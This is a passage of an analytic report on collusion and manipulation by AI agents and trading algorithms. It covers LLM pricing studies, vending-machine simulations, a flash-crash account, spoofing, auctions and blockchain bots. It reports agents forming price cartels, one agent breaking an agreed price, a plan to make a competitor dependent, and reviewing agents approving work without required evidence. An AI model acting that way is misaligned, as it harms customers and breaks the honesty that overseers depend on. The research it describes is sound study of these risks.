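| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
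| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The GPT sellers did badly because they charged too much. In 14 of their 20 runs, the price drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where so many customers stopped buying that the sellers would have earned more by competing. Their notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near their rivals' prices and adjust if the gap grew too large. Four sellers who all follow each other can end up at any price, and it is hard to name anything that such a market maximises.

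Opening prices explain much of the remaining difference in final prices. In all 220 cases for each model, Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped changing them, so markets that started higher tended to end higher. In four of the all-Gemini runs, the price settled at the opening price of 3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each seller made less than half of what it would have earned under competition.

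Mixing models made no significant difference to the profit gain, which averaged 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets. Markets that paired Gemini with another model had higher gains than the average of the two models' single-model markets, and markets that paired Claude with DeepSeek or GPT had lower gains. This pattern is tentative because none of the seven mixing effects in Lee's main test stayed significant after he corrected for running seven tests, and the effect of pairing Gemini with GPT changed sign between two batches of runs. The clearest case is the market with one seller of each model, where half of the runs ended near the competitive price.

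The model that kept prices up did not gain the most from them. DeepSeek sellers earned more than every other model they were paired with, Claude sellers earned more than Gemini or GPT, and Gemini sellers earned more than only GPT. When Gemini met DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged an average of 1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That six-cent difference was enough to put DeepSeek's profit gain at 87% and Gemini's at 59%. Once the market had settled, a Gemini seller whose rival had just undercut it lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, though such a gap would normally invite retaliation. The high price lasted with little punishment for undercutting, somewhat as Rosa's did against Tom.

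### Patience, data and what the agent sees

Other experiments show how easily prices can come down. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and varied one feature of the market at a time. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by changing the period over which it was to maximise profit.

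| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
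| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the example of the two sellers and the threat, where high prices last only if both sellers are patient enough and can see each other's price cuts. A less obvious result is that a difference in size gave the models different roles, with the larger one tending to set the high price and the smaller one tending to follow it.

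The figure for four sellers is low compared with Lee's, where four Claude sellers charged over 40% more than the competitive price. The two studies used different models, and Lee's results show that the choice of model can easily make that much difference. In both studies, two different language models could still keep prices up. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a language-model agent with a Q-learner was much less effective at this, because the Q-learner doesn't follow when the language-model agent holds out for a higher price.

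A crude program that does follow is enough, however. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent like Fish and colleagues' with a program that raised its price one step after every sale and lowered it one step after every round without one. From the third round on, the agent matched the program's price. They split the customers, the program took this as a reason to go up, and by round 21 both were charging the maximum allowed. (This was a single run.)

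Bichler and colleagues also kept the type of agent fixed and changed the information it received. Agents that received the full list of both sellers' past prices kept prices around the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price cut the increase over the competitive price roughly in half, and so did replacing the full list with a summary. Doing both reduced it further. When the agents also chose probabilities for a range of prices and updated them only every 50 rounds, the average price was 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Asking for probabilities alone made no difference. Each version had only five runs, and runs with restricted information varied widely, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

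The contrast was sharper in a market for identical goods, where even a slightly lower price wins every customer. Buyers kept 15% of the total gains from trade when both agents saw everything, and 95% when both used summaries and couldn't see each other's prices. An audit that examined only the model and its instructions could miss this difference. But hiding prices doesn't reliably keep them low. In one run, only one agent could see its rival's prices, and it kept returning to a high price. The other agent noticed that it was still making sales at higher prices, raised its own price too, and took 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds.

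### When agents can write to each other

In those experiments the sellers could communicate only through their prices, if at all. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which agents could also exchange messages. Each of the three to eight agents had a wholesale cost of 10 and the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

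Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker. Sellers with the same costs would also reach the same price, just above 10, if they competed hard, and the post doesn't give the matched price or the number of runs. Anthropic's explanation is that copies of one model tend to act alike in the same situation. This tendency could produce matching prices at any level, and in another of Anthropic's games it led all the agents to stop cooperating at the same moment.

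Longer simulations give agents more chances to make and break deals. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark designed by the testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices. In the Arena, a competitive version also run by Andon Labs, several agents have machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel there in early 2026. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the agent wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

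Later models differed, with no steady trend. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than its predecessors. In a contest between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, only Fable 5 started any price collusion. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

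Language-model sellers can agree on a price and then undercut it. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately lowered its own price to $2.14. The two sellers' game contains the same incentive to undercut, though here it saved customers only one cent a bottle. TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

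When a joint practice does take hold, it may continue after its cause is gone. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work. A reward had led them to approve work without the evidence their rules required. Most pairs kept doing this after the reward stopped, even when told it had. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh copy, the copy at first followed the rules, while its partner mostly kept breaking them. Erasing both agents' memories ended the practice every time.

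Pairs of Q-learners tended to restore high prices, but this tendency mostly disappeared when the learners were given new partners. Cahyono's agents, by contrast, each carried their habit with them in their own records. It is unclear whether a price agreement would last in the same way, because his market trials gave no usable result. Fresh agents in those trials didn't price competitively to begin with, so he couldn't tell a lasting agreement from their normal behaviour.

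### Who intended the high prices?

Some of these agents intended to fix prices, since they wrote this down as a goal and acted on it. Opus 4.6 set out to coordinate prices and then wrote that the coordination had worked. The agents in Anthropic's game named a minimum price and agreed to it. Sol's case is slightly different because Sol intended the others to keep their prices up but did not intend to do so itself.

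Fish and colleagues' agents are harder to classify. An agent that writes "avoid a price war" has a goal, but that goal is to protect its own profit, and high prices for everyone are a side effect.

The followers had no goal for the market. DeepSeek's sellers profited by charging slightly less than Gemini's, and the crude program in Bichler and colleagues' experiment responded only to whether it had made a sale. Either could help keep a price high without representing that price as a goal. The GPT sellers reached the highest prices in Lee's study while trying only to stay close to one another.

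The owners, real or imagined, had mostly asked only for profit. The Arena is a partial exception. According to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's role in Anthropic's safety tests, the instructions in one set of runs included a threat to shut down agents that did badly. This puts more pressure on an agent than an ordinary shopkeeper's instructions would, though it still doesn't ask for a cartel. Owners can also tell their agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to such an instruction, but Lee reports that in *Institutional AI* (2026) a ban in the prompt failed where outside enforcement worked.

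All this sorting relies on what the agents wrote, which is better evidence for some claims than for others. The swapped notes in Fish and colleagues' experiment show that a written plan can change the next price, as expected, since the agent reads its notes before it acts. The experiment doesn't show that the notes contain all the reasons for a price, or the real ones. Lee, like Bichler and colleagues, cites research in which a model's stated reasoning didn't match what produced its answer, and both papers treat the notes as descriptions of behaviour.

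Lee's word counts show that an investigator who searched the agents' notes for "collusion" would have accused the wrong sellers. DeepSeek's agents used "collude" or "collusion" in 34% of their notes, more often than Gemini's (23%) or Claude's (21%), yet markets with only DeepSeek sellers were far more competitive. Half of those markets ended near the competitive price, and the agents described even that outcome as tacit collusion. GPT's agents used the words in only 0.1% of their notes but charged the highest prices.

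An agent's notes also depend on what its owner lets it see. When Bichler and colleagues gave agents full price histories that included the rival's prices, at least 96% of their notes discussed the rival or how to respond to it. When the agents got summaries instead and the rival's prices were hidden, at most 6% did. So an owner may give an agent goals concerning competitors just by connecting it to a feed of their prices.

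A message to a rival is stronger evidence than a private note. Sol's offer of a $2.15 minimum was an act that changed what the other sellers did, whatever process inside the model produced it. A court can read such a message as it would a letter between two managers. Cases are harder when there are no messages and the notes mention only profit.

### Bargaining for people who can't tell the difference

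Agents that negotiate for people can also produce a pattern that nobody planned. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each received $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded with one another for a week without checking back with them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

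Anthropic ran three more versions of the market at the same time, for research only. In two of the four versions, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got an estimated $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, when the average price was about $20. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. The completed deals weren't a random sample, and the estimates may be somewhat too high if Opus agents were better at picking good opportunities.

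These two effects nearly cancel out. If both the buyer and the seller switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only about 23 cents. Each person gains by having the better agent, whatever the other side has, but once everyone has it, prices are back almost where they started. (The extra deals would still be a benefit.)

Telling agents to bargain aggressively didn't help much. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the instruction had no significant effect. Buyers who told their agents to be aggressive didn't pay less either. The model, which people didn't choose, mattered more than their negotiating instructions.

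The participants did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because a sample of 28 would more often than not fail to show a preference for Opus even if two-thirds of all users had one. But these people had seen the results of all four markets before ranking them. Outside an experiment, the owner of the bike would see only the $38 and have no reason to look for another agent.

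## Crashes and unplanned manipulation among trading algorithms

On a financial exchange, a trading program receives little more than prices and quantities, and thousands of other programs may respond to the same figures within a fraction of a second. Such a market can crash without anyone intending it. In simulations, trading programs have also behaved like a cartel, or like swindlers who push up a price and then sell. Nobody planned these outcomes, but only the cartel and the swindle are strategic, because they would make sense as moves by somebody trying to make money.

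### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000 at the time. Chilton (2010), then a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, pointed out in *Crash Cart* that traders had been nervous all day because of bad economic news from Europe.

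The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program set sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, although the company had once needed more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts.

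High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute and rarely hold much for long, bought some of these contracts. With few other buyers, they soon resold them, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

This reselling raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Suppose other business accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands $k$ times before it reaches somebody who keeps it. If total volume settles at $V$, then

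$$V = 10{,}000 + 0.09\,k\,V, \quad\text{so}\quad V = \frac{10{,}000}{1-0.09k}.$$

| Times each contract changes hands | Total volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |

Above about 11 resales the volume never settles, and sales and volume keep raising each other until something else stops them. (The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute.)

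Meanwhile, buyers were withdrawing. By 2:45:28, the outstanding orders to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped all trades for five seconds, though traders could still place and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. During the fall, some traders had bought E-minis and sold shares against them, which spread the selling to the stock market. Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the pause because few buyers were left to meet the sell orders still arriving, some triggered automatically by the earlier falls. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. By 3:08, most prices were back near their earlier levels.

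*The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, from over 15,000 accounts. It classifies the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. As a group, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts. The relationship between holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as on the previous days for the high-frequency traders, but it changed for the slower market makers.

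In an earlier version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". Shortly before the pause, these traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further. They had not changed their behaviour, but its effect depended on who else was buying. Reselling within seconds does little damage when buyers who intend to hold soon turn up, but it can speed up a fall when there are none.

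The crash was a case of runaway feedback, in which each sale makes further sales more likely. The fund's program aimed only to keep its sales at 9% of the volume. The crash did not serve that goal, and it got the fund a worse price. The pause in trading was an accidental test of whether something in the market was holding prices down. If so, prices should have kept falling once trading resumed. They recovered instead, whereas the pairs of Q-learning sellers returned to their unusual prices after a disturbance.

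### Speculators who hold back

Speculators in a cartel make more money by each trading less. Suppose two speculators learn that a share is worth £12 more than its current price, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price by £1. The sums are the same as for the two firms choosing how much to produce. If the speculators compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by £8, and each makes £16,000. If each bought only 3,000, the price would rise by £6 and each would make £18,000, but either could make more by buying 4,500 while the other still bought 3,000.

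When the speculators hold back, the price moves only halfway to the share's true value instead of two-thirds of the way, so other investors who rely on the price learn less from it.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this temptation in a more realistic market. Each round has a new asset, and a few speculators receive private information about its value. Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons. Another group of investors ignores the news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sees the total orders and sets a price, weighing the cost of holding stock against the risk of getting the price wrong. In the simulations, Q-learning programs take the speculators' place. Each program receives the current asset's value and the previous round's value and price, then chooses how much to trade. The programs cannot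 see each other's orders or communicate.

When there is little noise, the programs learn something close to a price trigger. They hold back after the price moves moderately in response to the news and trade aggressively after it moves a lot. Early on, while their rivals are still acting at random, aggressive trading is most profitable. Once they all trade aggressively, its estimated value falls, and the programs learn from occasional experiments that holding back is more profitable after a moderate price move. Holding back then produces another moderate move, which returns them to the same situation. They have no such experience after large moves, so their estimates still favor aggressive trading there, and this response acts as a punishment for any program that trades too much.

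The trigger works only if the price reveals what the speculators did. In the example, buying 4,500 shares instead of 3,000 makes the price rise by £7.50 instead of £6. That £1.50 difference is easy to see if noise traders usually move the price by 20p, but not if they usually move it by £5. Dou and colleagues also show that the trigger fails when few investors ignore the news. Speculators must then trade cautiously to avoid giving their information away, and it is too hard to tell from the price who has held back.

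When there is a lot of noise, the programs trade cautiously for a different reason, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Luck affects large orders more than small ones. If noise traders push the price up by an extra £5, a speculator loses £20,000 on an order of 4,000 shares and £15,000 on one of 3,000. After a few losses like this, a program lowers its estimate for large orders and stops placing them, so it gets no new results to correct the estimate. A lucky gain causes no lasting error, because the program places more large orders and soon corrects its estimate. Each program can make this mistake without reacting to the others.

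Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that the programs' profits were above the competitive level when noise was low or high, but not in between. Collusion can therefore end as noise rises from a low level and return as it rises further. At both low and high noise, prices carried less information and it became harder to trade without moving them.

Only the price trigger looks like system-level agency, because the programs return to trading cautiously after a period of aggressive trading, whereas over-pruned programs just keep neglecting a profitable option. The dispute over whether pricing programs really punish one another or just drift back to their usual prices may also apply to the price trigger.

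The financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion. *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper says there isn't one. He is right about the everyday meaning, and even "tacit collusion" is a stretch for programs whose large orders did badly only by chance. But a different name wouldn't change the profits or make prices more informative.

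### Planning ahead of the crowd

The programs in that market only react to past results. A newer paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026), considers programs that also predict how their trades today will affect the market later. Its model assumes that some investors buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Other traders would normally correct the resulting pricing errors, but they can't trade enough to do so fully.

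Suppose good news raises a share's true value from £100 to £110. Speculators buy heavily and push the price to £115, the rise attracts trend-followers who push it to £125, and the speculators sell to them before the price drops back to £110. A speculator acting alone may be too small to start this, and several would have to trust each other not to sell early. If two of them planned to sell together on Thursday for an average of £118, either would do better to sell everything on Wednesday at £122 and leave the other with a falling price. Knowing this, the other would want to sell on Tuesday. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so the plan fails for the same reason as cooperation in the two sellers' game with a known last round.

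A second problem, according to Dou, is that it is hard to punish a speculator for deviating from the group's strategy if no large bubble has formed. Speculators overcome both problems in some equilibria, and the simulations test whether programs can find these equilibria. When trend-following was strong, programs trained by reinforcement learning with a planning module did find them. They came to create bubbles together and then unwind their positions together, using a more complicated set of price triggers. Goldstein reports that simpler Q-learners in the same market did not produce this pattern.

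He describes the programs as manipulating prices without communication or explicit intention. They clearly don't intend an agreement with each other, since no program can propose one, but it is less clear that they don't intend the bubble. A program that buys because it predicts that its purchases will draw in trend-followers represents a higher price as a step towards profit, which is at least close to intending it. Whether these programs do this depends on what their planning modules predict.

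The result also depends on investors who keep chasing prices despite losing money. In a real market, these investors might learn to stop or run out of funds, as the worse forecaster did in the coin bets. New ones may well replace them, but there could still be long periods with too few for the programs to exploit.

### Misleading orders

A trader can also mislead others by placing large orders that she means to cancel, which is known as spoofing. This works because exchanges publish waiting orders, and many traders treat a large surplus of buy orders as a sign that the price will rise. American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao with spoofing the E-mini market on many days, including the day of the flash crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Sarao intended to mislead other traders for profit, but that doesn't mean he intended the crash. How much he contributed to it remains disputed.

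A learning program can arrive at similar behaviour without intending to mislead anyone. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas showed this in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), using a simulated market maker that learned where to place its orders. Because other traders responded to the balance of waiting orders, the program could earn more by placing some orders for their effect on that balance. It did so more often when it had a higher tolerance for the risk of holding unsold stock. Its instructions did not mention manipulation, and it learned only that such orders were followed by higher profits.

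In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) let a learning trader control a language model as well as trade. The model posted to a social media feed that the other simulated traders read, and the learning trader adjusted the tone of the posts to increase its profit. In both experiments, the researchers gave the program a way to influence other traders and made those traders respond to it, so neither shows that a program would invent manipulation without that help. On a real exchange, though, any program that can place and cancel orders already has the tool used in the first experiment.

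### Automated bidders and second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding their true value is each bidder's best choice whatever the others do, because a bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. If an item is worth £10 to Maya and £9 to Leo, and both bid honestly, Maya gets it for £9.

Suppose Maya and Leo instead each enter what the item is worth to them into a learning program, and the programs bid in a long series of such auctions. Maya's program learns to bid more than £9, because lower bids sometimes lose. Leo's program then earns nothing whatever it bids, so its results don't favour a bid of £9 over one of £2. If its bids stay spread evenly between zero and £9, Maya pays £4.50 on average. The auctioneer might suspect that Maya had paid Leo to bid low.

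Leo can now gain by lying to his own program. If he says the item is worth £20, the program learns to bid more than £10 and wins every time. Maya's program then has no reason to bid high, and Leo pays about £5 for something worth £9 to him. Kolumbus and Nisan proved in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2022) that people can have this incentive to lie in second-price auctions. For the programs they studied, users do best by telling their programs the truth in first-price auctions, where the winner pays her own bid.

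Honest bidding can also fail because of the goal the owner sets. Many advertisers tell a program to win as much advertising as possible, as long as its total value covers its total cost. Suppose two advertising slots are worth £10 each to a shoe shop, and the highest rival bids are £4 and £14. A bid of £10 wins only the first slot. But a program that bids £15 for each wins both and pays £18 for £20 of value, as instructed. The shop gets the second slot even though it is worth £4 more to the rival. Such misallocation can happen without any advertiser wanting it or knowing about it. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved in 2019 that it can waste up to half of the possible total value when everyone bids through programs of this kind.

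### From simulated markets to real ones

The evidence for runaway feedback comes from trade-by-trade records of a real crash, but the evidence that trading programs learn to collude or manipulate comes almost entirely from simulations. Goldstein explains that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms. He argues that simulations are still quite credible because a program, unlike a human volunteer, doesn't know whether it is in a laboratory.

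That removes only one source of error. The same program can behave differently against different opponents, and every simulation uses invented ones. In most of the simulations described here, some of the other traders follow fixed rules and don't adapt when they are exploited. Real firms also replace programs that lose money, and may do so long before a slow-learning program's behavior has settled.

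The choice of program can matter just as much. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had Q-learners and language models decide whether to withdraw their money from an investment fund. The Q-learners all withdrew even when the fund's investments were sound, because early losses had taught them to avoid staying in. The language models never withdrew in that situation, but they were harder to predict when the fund's prospects were middling. Results for Q-learners may therefore not hold for the software that hedge funds use. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) ran a simulation based on more realistic market data and found that more advanced learning programs behaved in a similar pattern to ideally rational traders but responded less strongly.

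It is also unclear how common such software is. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. Klement writes in *The downside of AI for investment analysis* that AI-driven investing doesn't yet make up a major share of the market. Both could be right if most of these programs only help carry out trades that people have chosen. Dou and colleagues mention that American regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, so the method is at least in use.

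Some field evidence points to a simpler danger, that investors with similar software make similar trades. The Straits Times' *Wall Street's AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes a study in which Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen examined nearly one million fund holdings and found that portfolios had grown more alike as AI spread through the industry, especially at firms that used it more. The funds may have reached the same conclusions from the same data without colluding. But funds that own the same shares may also try to sell them at the same time, as too many traders did in May 2010.

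Records like those Kirilenko and colleagues used could help test for price triggers. Investigators could look for a few accounts that usually trade cautiously on news but become aggressive after a price moves more than the news justifies. They would still have to rule out ordinary explanations, such as traders treating the large move as news in itself. Over-pruning would be much harder to find, because programs that have stopped placing large orders look just like cautious traders.

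## What payments, code and contracts let a collection of agents do

A trading program can only buy and sell what its exchange lists. A collection of agents can do much more if its members can also pay strangers to work, trigger actions automatically and commit to future actions. Software can now do all three, using payments, code and contracts.

### What each channel adds

Paid workers don't need to share the payer's goal or even know what it is. A courier can move a parcel for £8 without asking why anyone wants it moved. A person or a program can therefore divide a job among a dozen strangers, none of whom could describe the whole job.

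Payment also lets successful behaviour finance its own growth. Suppose two programs each start with £1,000 of goods to resell. One makes 2% a week, the other makes 1%, and both put all their profits into more goods. After two years the first has about £7,840 and the second about £2,810. The first program now holds 74% of the total instead of half, although neither program has changed what it does. Unlike Alchian's market selection, this doesn't require anyone to go bankrupt. An owner who withdrew the profits every week would stop this growth.

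A smart contract is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together) that holds assets and moves them when set conditions hold, without anyone's approval. A bank manager who is entitled to sell a borrower's house can decide to wait until after Christmas, but a smart contract has no such discretion. This makes a collection of agents faster and more predictable, but it also removes the moment when someone might have noticed a problem.

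A contract commits somebody to future conduct, which makes promises and threats believable. In the two sellers' game, undercutting a high-priced rival earns 12 instead of 10. Suppose each first puts a deposit of 4 into a smart contract, which returns it only to a seller that charges the high price. The profits become:

| | Second seller: high | Second seller: low |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller: high** | 10, 10 | 3, 8 |
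| **First seller: low** | 8, 3 | 2, 2 |

The high price is now the better choice whatever the rival does, even if the sellers meet only once, so they no longer need to be patient. Courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, but a smart contract would keep the deposit without involving a court. However, the contract can use only data on the ledger, so somebody may have to enter the prices the sellers charged. Sellers who set up such a contract plainly intend the high price.

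The same device can help strangers work for each other. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026), a proposal for an economy of independent AI agents, describes one agent hiring another to do a computation. The hiring agent deposits the payment in a contract, which releases it after receiving a cryptographic proof that the work is complete. Neither agent has to trust the other or be able to sue it. But a program must be able to check the work, which is much harder for a translation than for a computation.

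### Three loans and a falling price

In automatic lending, all these channels can combine to produce a result that nobody chose. A borrower deposits tokens as collateral, and if their price falls to a set level, the contract lets outsiders close the loan. ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, reports in *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025) that an outsider who repays the loan receives collateral worth more than the repayment. Someone who repays £80 and gets tokens worth £84 has good reason to sell them at once, before their price falls further. The borrower agreed to these terms in advance and can't object.

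Suppose three loans are backed by the same token, with forced sales triggered when its price falls to 95, 90 and 85. Each sale lowers the price by 6. Bad news then takes the price from 100 to 95.

| Event | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 100 | 95 |
| Sale of the first loan's collateral (trigger 95) | 95 | 89 |
| Sale of the second loan's collateral (trigger 90) | 89 | 83 |
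| Sale of the third loan's collateral (trigger 85) | 83 | 77 |

The news accounts for 5 points of the fall and the forced sales for the other 18. Every contract worked as written, but each protected one lender without accounting for the others. The second and third borrowers lost their collateral even though the news alone would not have brought the price down to their triggers.

A small change in how much each sale lowers the price can greatly affect how far it falls. If each sale lowered the price by 4, the fall would end at 91 after the first sale, but if each lowered it by 5, the price would end at 80. Buyers could also stop the fall if they stepped in quickly enough. As in the flash crash, each sale triggers the next, but here no exchange can stop trading for five seconds unless the contracts provide for a pause.

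Human lenders might do no better, since a lender who expects the others to sell would want to sell first. But they could call one another and agree to wait a day.

The price record wouldn't show whether anyone had planned the fall. The triggers are visible on a public blockchain, so a trader who wanted cheap tokens could sell just enough to push the price to 95, and the contracts would then drive it lower.

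### Bots that bid for a place in the queue

On a blockchain, the order of transactions can decide who profits. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) recorded in *Flash Boys 2.0* how trading bots competed for position on Ethereum, a large blockchain for smart contracts. Transactions there wait in public view until they are added to the ledger in a new block. In 2019 a block appeared about every 15 seconds. The miners, whose computers produced the blocks, chose which transactions to include and in what order, and they usually put those with the highest fees first.

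In November 2018, somebody offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price, probably because of a typing error. A bot could buy the token cheaply and sell it to that person in a single transaction that would go through only if both trades succeeded. The trade was worth about $267 to the first bot to complete it. Two bots competed on the transaction fees they offered, making 85 bids in under 14 seconds. The winning bid came after about five seconds and cost its owner about $5, while the loser paid roughly $1.50 for its failed attempt. Both bots kept bidding for several more seconds, until the fee on offer was larger than the prize. Because a loser also pays something, a bot can do better by overpaying slightly than by losing.

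Over nine months of monitoring, Daian and colleagues found that such contests usually cost the bots much less than this. Most opportunities attracted only one bot, and in the median case the winner kept 65% of the revenue. Even when bots competed, winners kept most of the revenue on average. The researchers suspected that the bots were cooperating without any agreement, at the miners' expense.

Daian and colleagues' explanation starts with a rule in the network's software that a bot replacing its bid normally had to raise it by at least 12.5%. Over time, the bots' typical raises settled mostly at 12.5% or 15%. The researchers proved that two bots could keep bids down by taking turns to make the smallest raise. If one bids too early or too high, the other immediately bids so much that no profit remains. This is a Nash equilibrium with delays and timings like those the researchers measured.

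Uncertainty about when the next block will arrive helps keep the bots' bids low. If blocks came at fixed times, both bots would wait until the last moment and then bid nearly the whole prize. Because a block can arrive at any second, a bot that waits its turn may still win with a low bid, but it loses that chance if it provokes its rival.

Daian and colleagues don't claim that the bots cooperated perfectly, since perfect cooperation would have meant no bidding at all. Even partial cooperation is hard to infer from the size of the raises, because a bot that wasn't cooperating would also make the smallest raise that put it ahead, as in the paper's own model of simple counterbidding. A better test would be to make one bot raise its bid sharply, similar to the forced price cuts in the Q-learning experiments. Researchers could then see whether the rival bid enough to wipe out the profit or just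 bid slightly more.

The bots' profits also put the ledger at risk. A miner can take a profitable trade instead of leaving it to a bot, and one such trade earned 101.6 ether (Ethereum's currency) when the standard reward for a block was 3. With enough computing power, a miner could discard recent blocks and write new ones in which it made the best trades. Suppose a token rose from $1 to $3 in a day, and people traded a million of them at $1. An attacker who rewrote that day's blocks to buy all of those tokens at $1 would gain $2 million. Daian and colleagues cite an estimate that renting the necessary computing power would have cost about $1.78 million.

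The paper showed that such an attack could be profitable, but it didn't report that anyone had carried one out. Every bot needs a reliable ledger, yet the profits that bots compete for also give anyone who can rewrite the ledger a reason to do so.

### A reform that moved the problem

In September 2022, Ethereum replaced its miners with participants who deposit coins for a chance to add blocks. Most of them leave the ordering of transactions to specialists. ESMA explains that searchers look for profitable trades and submit them in sealed bids, builders assemble the trades into blocks, and the participant whose turn it is accepts the most profitable block. Daian and colleagues had predicted that sealed bids would probably become normal under such a system.

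Searchers now often pass on up to 90% of their revenue or more, which ESMA attributes to strong competition. The bots of 2019 gave up far less. The two figures cover different kinds of trade, but they suggest that any restraint the bots had learned did not last under the new rules.

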